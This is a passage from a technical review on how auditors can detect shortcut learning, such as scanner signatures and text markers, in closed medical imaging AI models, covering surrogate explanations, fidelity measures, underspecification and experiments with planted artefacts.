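A hospital's stored scores can also help an auditor find shortcuts that are spread over the whole image, such as scanner signatures. Hiding a few regions of the image leaves most of a signature in place.

A scanner signature is present in the images if some network can classify them by scanner. The closed model's score is associated with the signature if patients with the same disease tend to score higher on one scanner than on another. The model relies on the signature if changing only the signature changes the score. These three findings are easily confused, but a signature can be present without affecting the score, and the score can be associated with the signature even if the model doesn't rely on it.

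### How a device marks its images

Most digital X-ray detectors turn X-rays into light in a thin layer, where the light spreads slightly before sensors record it, which limits the image's sharpness. The noise depends on the detector's electronics and the number of X-rays that reach the detector. The manufacturer's software then smooths the noise, sharpens edges and converts the readings to grey levels using the manufacturer's own curve. A CT scanner computes each slice from measurements at many angles, using a filter that sets the balance between sharpness and noise. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, from broad shading to fine detail, and its software turns them into an image.

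*The K-Space Signature* (2026) isolated the noise of several MRI scanners and compared how strong it was at each frequency. Two GE scanner models had almost the same pattern, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, while patterns from different manufacturers were negatively correlated.

Standardising the images does not remove such differences. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) cropped every mammogram in three collections to the breast, blacked out everything else, including labels and markers, and rescaled the grey levels to a fixed range. A simple classifier using the activations of a mammography network still identified each image's collection almost perfectly. This was probably easier because one collection consisted of scanned film and the other two of digital images.

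The team also added cancer cases from the two outside collections to the training data of a screening model, while all its normal images still came from the original collection. On new images from the original collection, the model's AUC fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. This would happen if it had learned to recognise the outside collections instead of cancer. But the added cancers were more obvious than those typically found in screening, which could explain part of the drop.

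### Signatures in the data

Networks can identify the source of many kinds of medical image. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that told four public chest X-ray collections apart almost perfectly. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that several other types of network could also recognise chest X-ray collections. In a study of knee X-rays led by Dartmouth Health researchers, a network identified the clinical site with 98.2% accuracy, according to ZME Science. Networks in that study also predicted with 73% accuracy whether a patient avoided beer, presumably from cues such as the site, because knees show no trace of this.

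Collections and sites differ in their patients as well as their equipment, so these figures don't measure the scanner signature alone. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) controlled for one such difference in images of white blood cells by using the same mix of cell types from each of four scanners. Simple classifiers identified the scanner from the activations of 11 networks with an accuracy of 0.990 to 1.000, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Within a single cell type, the average accuracy was still 0.990. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used a stricter control, with several scanners digitising the same tissue specimens. When the activations were plotted, the images clustered by scanner rather than by specimen for four of the five networks tested.

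A network does not have to learn the signature during training. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the site from a network's activations, using brain MRI scans of 546 people from six sites. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.948 with a network trained on about 41,000 brain scans and 0.956 with the same network given random weights. Rahbar then shrank each scan to 12 by 12 by 12 voxels, each roughly 14 millimetres wide. Predicting the site directly from these tiny images, without a network, scored 0.95, while predicting sex scored only 0.33.

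Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis hardly changed the site scores, so the recorded differences between patients do not explain them. Fine noise can't be the whole explanation either, because shrinking the images that much would remove most of it. Rahbar had not aligned the heads or removed the skulls from the images, so the position of the head may also have revealed the site. An auditor who can identify the scanner from a surrogate's activations has therefore learned mainly about the images, and might have got the same result from an untrained network.

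### Ranking suspects from the data alone

An auditor with the closed model's training data can at least work out which attributes would make useful shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called G-AUDIT. It requires images, diagnoses and records of attributes such as site or year, but no access to the closed model.

For each attribute *A*, the method calculates how much it reveals about the diagnosis *Y*. This is the attribute's *utility*:

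*MI*(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. If the attribute carries no information about the diagnosis, the two are equal and the utility is zero. The method also trains a network to predict the attribute from the image. The attribute's *detectability* is how well these predictions match the true values. Because a network could predict the attribute by detecting the disease, Drenkow and colleagues train separate networks for each diagnosis when the disease affects the image.

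They applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image size were the most likely shortcuts, probably because they indicate the camera or clinic. All the images had been resized to the same dimensions before reaching the networks, so either the resizing left traces or the networks detected something else about the camera. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but did not help predict the diagnosis in these data.

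Drenkow and colleagues also estimated how much such a shortcut could hurt a model's performance. They added an easily visible mark that predicted the diagnosis as well as the real attributes did, trained a model on the marked images, and tested it on images where the mark went with the wrong diagnosis. The AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the mark kept its usual relation to the diagnosis. This is roughly a worst case, because the real attributes are harder to detect than the mark. An auditor would still have to test whether any particular closed model uses the real attributes.

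### Fifty segments with the same signature

Suppose that *f* gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.9 if any of its 50 segments carries a certain scanner's signature, and 0.2 otherwise. The auditor runs LIME on an X-ray whose segments all carry the signature. LIME makes copies of the image, hiding each segment with a probability of one half. The score changes only if all 50 segments are hidden, which has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 1.1 quadrillion. In practice, every copy scores 0.9, so the best linear formula is a constant of 0.9, with a coefficient of zero for every segment.

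The usual checks do not reveal the problem. The surrogate reproduces every score exactly, *R*² is undefined because the scores do not vary, and repeating the procedure gives the same zeros. An auditor could easily conclude that no part of the image affected the model's score, although the score depends entirely on the signature.

Fewer than 50 segments are enough to cause this problem. If ten segments each carry a sufficient cue, about one in 1,000 random copies hides all ten, and LIME typically uses about 1,000 copies. This example is plausible because most grid cells in Zech and colleagues' hospital-recognising network were enough on their own to identify an NIH image, although the cells draw on overlapping areas.

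Kernel SHAP does slightly better because it includes the fully masked image. It would divide the drop of 0.7 equally among the segments, giving each a coefficient of 0.014. The heatmap would be faint and even, with some noise from random sampling. Without that noise, a model whose score rises steadily with the share of segments that carry the signature would produce the same coefficients.

The auditor can detect this kind of redundancy with 51 queries, one for the fully masked image and one for each copy that shows a single segment. If nearly every segment raises the score to 0.9 by itself, including those over the shoulder or the background, the cue is probably diffuse. However, a radiograph with 49 of its 50 segments hidden is unlike anything in the training data, so *f* may also respond to the mask.

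### What a patch model can and cannot represent

A BagNet with 33-pixel patches can learn a scanner's noise and sharpness, since both are visible in a small piece of the image. The signature then raises the score of every patch. If one scanner adds 0.8 to each patch score, the image's log-odds also rise by 0.8, which multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.2. The heatmap becomes brighter everywhere but keeps its pattern. If the software rescales the colours separately for each image, the extra brightness disappears.

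An auditor should therefore compare the average patch score across scanners for patients with the same diagnosis. Background patches are especially useful because they contain no anatomy. If they also score higher on one scanner, the surrogate has probably learned something about that scanner.

Some signs of a site are too large to fit in a patch. X-ray machines have metal shutters, called collimators, that limit the beam and often leave a dark border. A patch on this border contains only a short stretch of edge, and a BagNet cannot combine such patches to tell whether the exposed area is square, oblong or round. It also cannot measure the size of the original image, although resizing may leave traces in the texture within a patch. It has just as much trouble representing brightness that changes slowly across the image. Rahbar's tiny brain images suggest that coarse features like these can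 be enough to identify a site. A BagNet's failure to find a scanner shortcut is therefore weak evidence that *f* has none.

### Regressing the score on scanner records

Like the mimic model in Distill-and-Compare, a surrogate for scanner signatures can use recorded features instead of image regions. In its simplest form, it is a regression of the closed model's log-odds on the hospital's records:

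ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × scanner B + *β*₂ × site 2 + *β*₃ × portable + *β*₄ × disease

Each input is 1 or 0. The coefficient *β*₁ is the average difference in log-odds between scanner B and scanner A for patients with the same site, view and disease status. Stored scores are enough to estimate it.

An invented example with two scanners shows why disease is included. The table gives the average log-odds for each group.

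| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| No disease | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Disease | 1.0 | 2.2 |

If 20% of the patients on scanner A and 80% of those on scanner B have the disease, the overall average log-odds are −1.4 and 1.6. Most of the 3.0 difference comes from the different disease rates. Among patients with the same disease status, a difference of 1.2 remains, which multiplies the odds by about 3.3.

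As with the PORTABLE tag, the remaining difference may reflect how ill the patients are. The auditor can add measures of severity and check whether the difference also appears among healthy patients, for whom severity matters less. It also helps to let the scanner's effect differ between healthy and diseased patients. A model that treats the signature as a sign of disease should give both groups higher scores on scanner B, whereas blur that hides disease should mainly lower the scores of diseased patients.

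The regression can't separate the effect of the site from that of the disease if the two always occur together. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) describes a case where each site contributed patients with only one diagnosis, and diagnostic accuracy became almost perfect. If each hospital owns one scanner, the auditor can't separate scanner from site either, and should report a single coefficient for both.

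The auditor could also use properties of the whole image as switches. For example, the auditor could divide an image into six frequency bands and either keep each band or replace it with one whose strength is typical of another scanner. There are only 64 combinations, so the auditor could submit all of them and fit a linear surrogate without random sampling. Noise reduction, sharpening and the grey-level curve could serve as switches in the same way. Zhang and colleagues varied sharpness and contrast separately, but did not fit such a surrogate to a closed diagnostic model. The switches would also alter signs of disease, since small nodules and fine fractures consist largely of fine detail.

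### The hip fracture study of 2019

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, controlled for patient and hospital data by matching instead of regression. They used 23,557 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Each image came with 5 patient traits, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 hospital process features, such as the scanner, department and order priority.

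Classifiers trained on the images distinguished the two most common scanner models with an AUC of 1.00 and the two main manufacturers with 0.98. They detected fractures with an AUC of only 0.78. A model that used the hospital features known when the image was taken, but not the image, reached 0.89.

The researchers then changed the test set by matching each of the 207 test images with a fracture to the most similar image without one. They repeated the matching, using more of the records each time to define similarity.

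| Images without a fracture | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| All in the test set | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem. An auditor could repeat the whole test on a closed model using stored scores, diagnoses and hospital records.

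Among patients who were alike in these respects, then, the score barely distinguished those with fractures from those without. Because the last step matched on many hospital features at once, the result can't show how much the scanner alone contributed. The model was also unusually prone to this failure. To save time, the researchers had reduced the 2,048 activations for each image to ten numbers that captured the main differences between images. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, so much of the information about fractures may never have reached the classifier.

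Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an Australian hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues, which kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching. That model first cropped the image to the hip joint, then processed the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 299 by 299. It was also trained on more images, 12% of them with fractures. The test was less demanding because the researchers had fewer records to match on, but the contrast still shows that a hip fracture model need not depend on such cues.

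### Encoding and reliance inside the model

The hip study's AUC of 1.00 was for recognising the scanner. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly cites the study as showing that the scanner predicts hip fractures with perfect accuracy.

Software from Cajas and colleagues looks for attributes in a model's *embeddings*, the lists of activations that it computes for each image. They tested 13 detection methods on chest X-ray embeddings, with sex, age and race as the attributes. In one collection, between 6 and 8 of the 13 methods detected sex, depending on the network. But three of the methods also gave false positives on every artificial dataset that contained no effect. Without those three, between 3 and 5 of the remaining 10 methods detected sex. The researchers recommend looking for agreement between methods, and they state that finding an attribute in the embeddings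 does not prove that the model relies on it. They did not test scanner signatures, and their methods need embeddings, which a product that returns only a score does not provide.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) provides direct evidence for this distinction. Its method, OSCAR, compares three models. The first is the model under audit, which detects a disease and may have been trained on biased data. The second is a baseline that detects the same disease but was trained on data in which the suspected attribute is balanced. The third predicts the attribute itself.

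For each model, OSCAR makes heatmaps of the test images, ranks the regions of each image by importance, and takes each region's median rank across the images. It then takes the rankings from the audited model and the attribute model, removes whatever the baseline's ranking can predict from each, and correlates what is left. A high *partial correlation* means that the audited model and the attribute model rank the same regions highly for reasons that the disease does not explain.

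In the chest X-ray experiment, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was sex. Of the 10,000 images used to train the audited model, 4,975 showed women with fluid and 4,975 showed men without it. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another. When Achara and colleagues added more women without fluid and men with it, the correlation fell towards zero. Yet a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the activations about equally well throughout, with an AUC of 0.924 for the most biased model and 0.909 for the balanced one. The models had nearly the same amount of information about sex available but used it differently.

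In chest X-rays, the regions behind the correlation with gender were spread over the image, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. Achara and colleagues tried to correct the models by weakening the activations in suspicious regions. This raised one network's accuracy for the worst-served group from 21% to 75% on photographs of faces, where the cues to gender were more local. For the same type of network on chest X-rays, accuracy for the worst-served group rose only from 26% to 30%.

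OSCAR has not been tested on scanner signatures and might miss them. The ranking ignores the overall level of a heatmap, so a signature that raises every region equally would not change the ranking. The heatmaps in the main experiments also require access to the network's internals. The method accepts any kind of heatmap, so an auditor could use masking to produce them instead, but these heatmaps can miss a redundant cue, as in the 50-segment example. The auditor also needs training data with the attribute recorded, to build the other two models.

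### How deep in the network a signature appears

Diffuse and local shortcuts also differ in how early a network can use them. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh trained networks to detect collapsed lungs after adding either random noise or a small square to the images. They attached a simple classifier to each of several layers and measured its confidence by how far its score was from 0.5. The network was already extremely overconfident in its earliest layers when trained with noise, but only in later layers when trained with squares. A few small filters can pick up noise, whereas a shape takes more processing. This pattern agrees with Pedersen and colleagues' tentative finding about scanner noise and chest drains, but an auditor would need access to the network's layers to observe it.

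The same experiments show how strongly the networks came to rely on each artefact. The table gives the difference between the share of collapsed lungs that a network detected in images with the artefact and the share it detected in images without it.

| How often the artefact matched the label in training | Noise | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never planted | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
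| 75% | 0.445 | 0.387 | 0.201 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.423 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

At 100%, the network trained with noise detected every collapsed lung that had the noise and none that lacked it. Boland and colleagues also tried CutMix, a training method that replaces part of each image with a piece of another. This reduced the difference to 0.126 for squares in random places and 0.503 for squares in a fixed place, but for noise the difference stayed at 0.993. Replacing part of an image can remove a square, but like masking, it leaves the noise in the rest of the image.

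The first row matters most for testing a closed model. A network never trained on the noise still detected collapsed lungs at different rates with and without it, and the corresponding difference for skin lesions was 0.409. Noise can hide fine texture that a sound model needs, so an auditor who adds one scanner's noise to another scanner's images should expect the score to change somewhat even without a shortcut. The auditor should compare that change with the effect of equally strong noise from a scanner that has no link to the disease.

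## Why matching outputs do not prove matching reasons

Finding that a surrogate *g* relies on an artefact, such as a text tag or scanner noise, counts against the closed model *f* only if *f* works in a similar way. Auditors usually cite high fidelity as evidence that it does, but fidelity compares outputs, and two models can give the same outputs for different reasons.

For yes-or-no answers, fidelity on a set of images *S* is

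fidelity(*S*) = (images in *S* on which *f* and *g* give the same answer) / (all images in *S*)

The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists alternatives for scores, such as the mean squared error and the correlation between the two models' outputs. All of these measures depend on which images the auditor puts in *S*.

### Agreement on 95% of scans

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 chest X-rays from one hospital. In 950 of them, a certain marker and the disease are either both present or both absent. The other 50 are bias-conflicting. The closed model *f* follows the marker and ignores the lungs, while the surrogate *g* follows the disease and ignores the marker.

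| Scans | Number | Answer of *f* | Answer of *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and disease | 475 | disease | disease |
| Neither | 475 | no disease | no disease |
| Marker only | 25 | disease | no disease |
| Disease only | 25 | no disease | disease |

The models agree on 95% of all scans but on none of the 50 bias-conflicting ones. Model *f* misses all 25 patients who have the disease without the marker and raises a false alarm for 25 healthy ones. An auditor who inspects *g* finds a sound model and may wrongly conclude from the 95% agreement that *f* is sound too.

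More scans from the same hospital would only measure the 95% more precisely. If *c* is the share of scans that are bias-conflicting, the overall figure is a weighted average:

fidelity = (1 − *c*) × fidelity on the other scans + *c* × fidelity on bias-conflicting scans

Fidelity here is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0, or 95%. If only 1% of scans were bias-conflicting, fidelity would be 99%. If a second hospital put the marker on a random half of its scans, about half would be bias-conflicting and fidelity would fall to about 50%, although neither model had changed.

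If the roles are reversed, so that *f* follows the disease and *g* follows the marker, fidelity is still 95%, because swapping the two models does not affect how often they agree. The auditor then finds that *g* uses the marker and wrongly concludes that the closed model *f* does too. Chormai and colleagues' student models learned to use pasted digits that their teachers barely used, which shows that this kind of mismatch can happen.

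Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes an analysis of COMPAS, a reoffending score, by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not seem to be linear and that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the race term may have made up for a poor fit to those two features. The linear model therefore could not show whether COMPAS uses race.

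The problem would disappear if *g* matched *f* on every possible image, since adding a marker would then change both outputs in the same way. This is possible for some models. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that turns a random forest, which combines many decision trees, into a single tree that gives the same output for every input. But the method requires access to the forest itself, and an auditor who can only submit queries has to compare *f* and *g* on a finite set of images.

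### Separate figures for the difficult images

The auditor should therefore report fidelity separately for ordinary scans, bias-conflicting scans, and scans from new sites. In the example, fidelity would be 100% on ordinary scans and 0% on bias-conflicting scans, which reveals the problem. The auditor should also report separate figures for scans with only the marker and scans with only the disease, because a model that uses the marker but still recognises obvious disease may be wrong only on scans with the marker alone.

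Research on fairness supports this rule. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) examines when a surrogate can reliably show whether a closed model treats groups of people equally. It proves that this reliability is tied more to gaps in fidelity between groups than to overall fidelity.

A surrogate with high overall fidelity can also miss what makes a model distinctive. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical values. Some surrogates had high fidelity but did not reproduce the networks' gain in accuracy over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the true values less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

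Each new site needs its own agreement figure because agreement at one source may not carry over to another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs 50 times, changing only the random seed. They tested the copies on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. On average, two copies disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of the ImageNet test images from the same classes. A surrogate with a different design from *f* could disagree with *f* at least as much at a new hospital.

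High fidelity on bias-conflicting scans is good evidence, but only about the artefact that defines the conflict. If the marker always appears with a black border, *f* may rely on the border while *g* relies on the marker, and the two will agree on every scan.

### When bias-conflicting images are scarce

When a hospital has only a few bias-conflicting scans, the auditor should report a confidence interval, preferably an exact one such as Clopper–Pearson, which remains valid for small samples. If *f* and *g* agree on all of 10 scans, the 95% interval for their agreement runs from 69% to 100%. If they agree on 8 of the 10, it runs from 44% to 97%. Agreement on all of 50 scans would raise the lower limit to 93%.

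Even ten scans can reveal a serious mismatch. Suppose the two models disagree on 50 of 1,000 scans, including 3 of the 10 bias-conflicting ones. If the auditor repeatedly picks 10 of the 1,000 scans at random, only about 1% of the draws will include at least three disagreements, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

D'Amour and colleagues used a similar permutation test on ten copies of a skin classifier, which differed in accuracy on particular skin types. For one skin type with 798 images, the differences were unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.03). Another skin type had only 109 images, which they considered too few for a reliable conclusion.

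The auditor can also search for more of these scans instead of sampling at random. For example, hospital records may identify healthy patients whose scans have a PORTABLE tag, and another hospital may use its markers differently. If there aren't enough real scans, the auditor can use edited ones. D'Amour and colleagues describe *contrastive evaluations*, which compare a model's outputs on versions of one image that differ in a single respect. The auditor could submit a healthy scan with and without the marker to both models and compare how much each model's log-odds change. Editing can leave its own traces, so the auditor should keep these results separate from those for real scans. If neither real nor edited scans are available, the auditor should report fidelity on bias-conflicting images as unknown.

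### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Two models can rely on different features even if they have the same design and training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that perform equally well on new images from the same source. The random seed, which sets the starting weights or the order of the training images, can determine which features the model relies on.

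They distinguish underspecification from cases where the data themselves favour the shortcut. For example, doctors may draw ink marks around skin lesions they already consider cancerous. The marks can contain information that the rest of the image lacks, so a model must use them to get the best test score. Separately trained copies should then share the fault, whereas under underspecification only some copies may have it.

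D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, varying only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 ordinary test images (*p* = 0.007). The team also compared how well two copies' scores matched the actual rate of disease. The match was nearly identical for the two copies on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

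This shows that the copies processed the images differently, but not which features they used. In the same study, researchers also measured how much language models relied on a specific shortcut, gender. They trained 100 versions of the model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and each version's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They then measured how strongly each version associated particular occupations with women or men. The correlation between these associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Versions with almost the same test score therefore relied on gender to very different degrees.

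In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four networks on each of five kinds of medical image. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Of these 1,000 models, only two were significantly less accurate than the best copy in their group. Yet the share of test images on which the copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

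Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a result showing that, under certain conditions, two independently trained copies of a model disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. If *f* and a proxy are both 90% accurate, agreement of about 90% is therefore roughly what to expect from two separate training runs, and is not evidence that the proxy has found the features that *f* uses.

### Heatmaps from retrained copies

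In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained an InceptionV3 network twice on the same chest X-rays and compared the two copies' heatmaps. They used an index that equals 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structural similarity. Depending on the heatmap method, the average similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 for collapsed lungs and from 0.27 to 0.84 for pneumonia. It was usually lower when they compared the InceptionV3 with a DenseNet121.

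XRAI, the method with the most similar heatmaps, also failed a basic check because its heatmaps changed too little when Arun and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. Some of the similarity therefore probably came from the X-ray itself, which was the same for both copies. An auditor should not treat agreement between two heatmaps as proof that the models agree.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, used a stricter measure. They repeatedly trained a DenseNet-121 to detect fluid in the lungs and computed a SHAP explanation for each test image. A simple classifier then tried to tell which of two copies each explanation came from. If it is right with probability *M*, the consistency of the two copies is

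consistency = 1 − 2 × |*M* − 0.5|

Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess which copy produced an explanation and 0 if it is always right. The average was 0.33, so the classifier identified the right copy about 83% of the time. The explanations differed partly in the lungs and heart and partly in the background, where Watson and colleagues suspect that each copy had learned its own spurious correlations. But a small, systematic difference is enough to tell two copies apart, so the heatmaps may look alike to a radiologist even when consistency is low.

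Heatmaps can also differ because networks use different but equally useful regions. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared networks that diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the retina. For two of the four types of network, the median correlation between heatmaps from separately trained copies was mostly between 0 and 0.25. The study suggests that several regions may each contain enough information for the diagnosis, so two copies can use different ones and perform equally well. The same could apply to a marker and a lung opacity, and may explain why the two equally accurate DenseNets in the CT study had such different heatmaps.

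Not every study finds such instability. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures look to people. Heatmaps were typically stable between copies of the same network, but usually agreed only weakly between different types of network with similar performance. The stability is less surprising given that only the last few layers were retrained for each copy. The weak agreement between types matters more for auditors using a proxy, because they rarely know the closed model's design.

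In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared heatmaps only where two models gave the same answer. They treat low agreement between heatmaps as evidence that the models used different parts of the input, but not as conclusive evidence, because a heatmap does not show how a network computes its answer.

Summaries over many images seem more reliable than single heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* reports that the main correlations from OSCAR, a method that correlates the importance of image regions between models, stayed stable across repeated analyses with new random seeds.

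An auditor who uses proxies should therefore train several, say ten, with different seeds and designs, and count how many rely on the artefact across a set of images. If all ten do, most models trained on that data probably learn to use it, and there is good reason to suspect that *f* does too. If only three do, *f* could easily be one of the models that don't. The proportion is not the probability that *f* uses the artefact, because the auditor's ten models are not a random sample of those the vendor might have trained.

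### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin goes further and argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, which need no separate explanation, instead of explanations of closed ones. In Rudin's argument, an explanation model must sometimes be wrong about the original, because one that was always right would be equivalent to the original and could replace it. If an explanation model is right 90% of the time, users who don't know which 10% of cases are wrong cannot trust any single explanation. Distilled students of photograph classifiers agreed with their teachers less than 90% of the time. Higher agreement would not solve the problem, because a model with nearly identical outputs can still use different features.

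This is a good reason to replace a closed model if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Rudin rejects the common belief that interpretable models are always less accurate, citing three simple rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy. The patch models described earlier partly support this, although their accuracy depends on the disease and their patch scores still come from opaque layers.

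Rudin proposes that regulators ban closed models from certain high-stakes uses where an interpretable model performs equally well. Under a milder proposal, organisations that introduce closed models would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

An auditor, however, cannot choose the vendor's model. Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from keeping their models secret and sees policy as the only way around this. Until such a policy exists, refusing to use surrogates would leave some closed products with less scrutiny.

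An auditor can also tolerate wrong explanations from a surrogate better than a doctor can. A doctor who trusts a wrong explanation may give a patient the wrong treatment, but an auditor who uses the surrogate only to generate hypotheses can test each one on *f*, so a wrong hypothesis wastes some queries. Rudin suggests calling the output of many explanation methods "summaries of predictions", which describes this use well.

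This reply works better for artefacts that the surrogate reveals than for those it misses, because an auditor is unlikely to test for an artefact they haven't thought of. LIME with SLIC segments usually failed to pick out the small codes on scanned documents, so Rudin seems too confident in writing that even an explanation model would have exposed the reliance on the word "portable" in Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

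### Conclusions from positive and negative findings

How much a finding reveals about *f* depends on how the auditor built *g*.

| Surrogate | *g* relies on the artefact | *g* does not rely on the artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Hiding that region probably changes *f*'s score on this image | *f* may still use an artefact that is diffuse, repeated elsewhere or merged into a larger segment |
| Distilled | *f*'s scores vary with the artefact, or with something that accompanies it in the audit images | *f* probably relies on it little, if fidelity is high on bias-conflicting images; otherwise inconclusive |
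| Proxy | The training data make the shortcut available to models like *g* | Models like *g* can do without it, but *f* may still use it |

A positive finding from a local surrogate is the most directly tied to *f*, because *f* produces every score used in the fit. But it applies to only one image, and the fill colour may have caused part of the effect. Knab and colleagues point out that if the heatmap changes from run to run, the auditor may not know whether the cause is LIME or the closed model. A negative finding is weak evidence even when *g* fits well, as with the 50 segments that all carried the same scanner signature. A developer could also deliberately design a model so that explanations based on altered images don't reveal its shortcuts.

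Of the three, only a distilled surrogate can provide substantial evidence across many patients that *f* does not use an artefact. The artefact must vary independently of the disease in the audit images, and *g* must be able to represent it. For example, a BagNet that cannot measure image size cannot show that *f* ignores it. Findings that *f* does use an artefact also depend on this independence.

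A positive finding from a proxy proves that the artefact predicts the label in the training data and that at least one model used the shortcut. The finding is more likely to apply to *f* if the artefact is easy to learn. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to rely on features that are simpler or less noisy than the relevant ones. A metal letter that looks the same on every X-ray is simpler and less noisy than most signs of pneumonia.

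Finding no shortcut in a proxy provides little evidence that *f* uses none, especially if the two models differ in size. The same survey reports that very large models are more prone to shortcuts, because they can memorise the training images in which the shortcut fails. In Abbasi's experiments with internet traffic, by contrast, the small students relied on a planted feature more than their larger teacher did. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a small proxy will rely on shortcuts at least as much as *f* does.

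## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Nobody knows for certain what a commercial product relies on, so it is hard to judge whether an audit method finds real shortcuts. Researchers therefore build models with a known fault by adding an artefact to the training images of one class. They confirm that the trained classifier relies on the artefact, then check whether an explanation reveals this.

Two studies that planted shortcuts in X-rays reached different conclusions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that explanations mostly failed to reveal the artefact when the user did not already suspect it. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, concluded that two of the six explanation methods they tested were reliable. Neither study audited a closed commercial product.

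### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues trained models on three tasks: assigning hand X-rays to five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty; grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4; and recognising ten breeds of dog in photographs. The hand task used 12,282 training images and the knee task used 5,778. The planted artefacts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each artefact marked the pre-puberty class in the hand X-rays and grade 2 in the knee X-rays.

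Planting an artefact does not guarantee that the model uses it, so the team measured reliance with a *spurious score*:

spurious score = *P*( *f*(*x* with artefact) = *j*, given that *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

Here *x* is an image without the artefact and *j* is the class that the artefact marked in training. Suppose a model assigns 160 of 200 clean hand X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 144 of these to pre-puberty, the score is 144/160 = 0.90. If it moves only 12, the score is 0.075.

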